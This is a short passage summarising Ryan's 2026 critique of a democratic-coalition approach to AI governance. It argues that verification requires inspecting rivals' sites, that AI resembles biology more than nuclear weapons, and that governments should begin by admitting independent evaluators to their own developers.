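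*The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) argues that Amodei's approach neglects verification. Verification requires access to the sites that pose the danger, and a coalition that excludes its rivals has no right to inspect theirs. The nuclear treaties included rivals from the start. Ryan acknowledges that the strongest counterexample is the United States' rejection in 2001 of a draft system for verifying the ban on biological weapons, which ended a decade of negotiations. AI research is probably more comparable to biology than to nuclear weapons, because it also leaves few traces outside the laboratory. Ryan concludes that because inspections are difficult, governments should begin designing them early.

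A government could start by requiring its own developers to admit independent evaluators. It would then learn what inspectors need to see and which secrets developers can keep. Without such inspections, it could not prove its own compliance to a rival.
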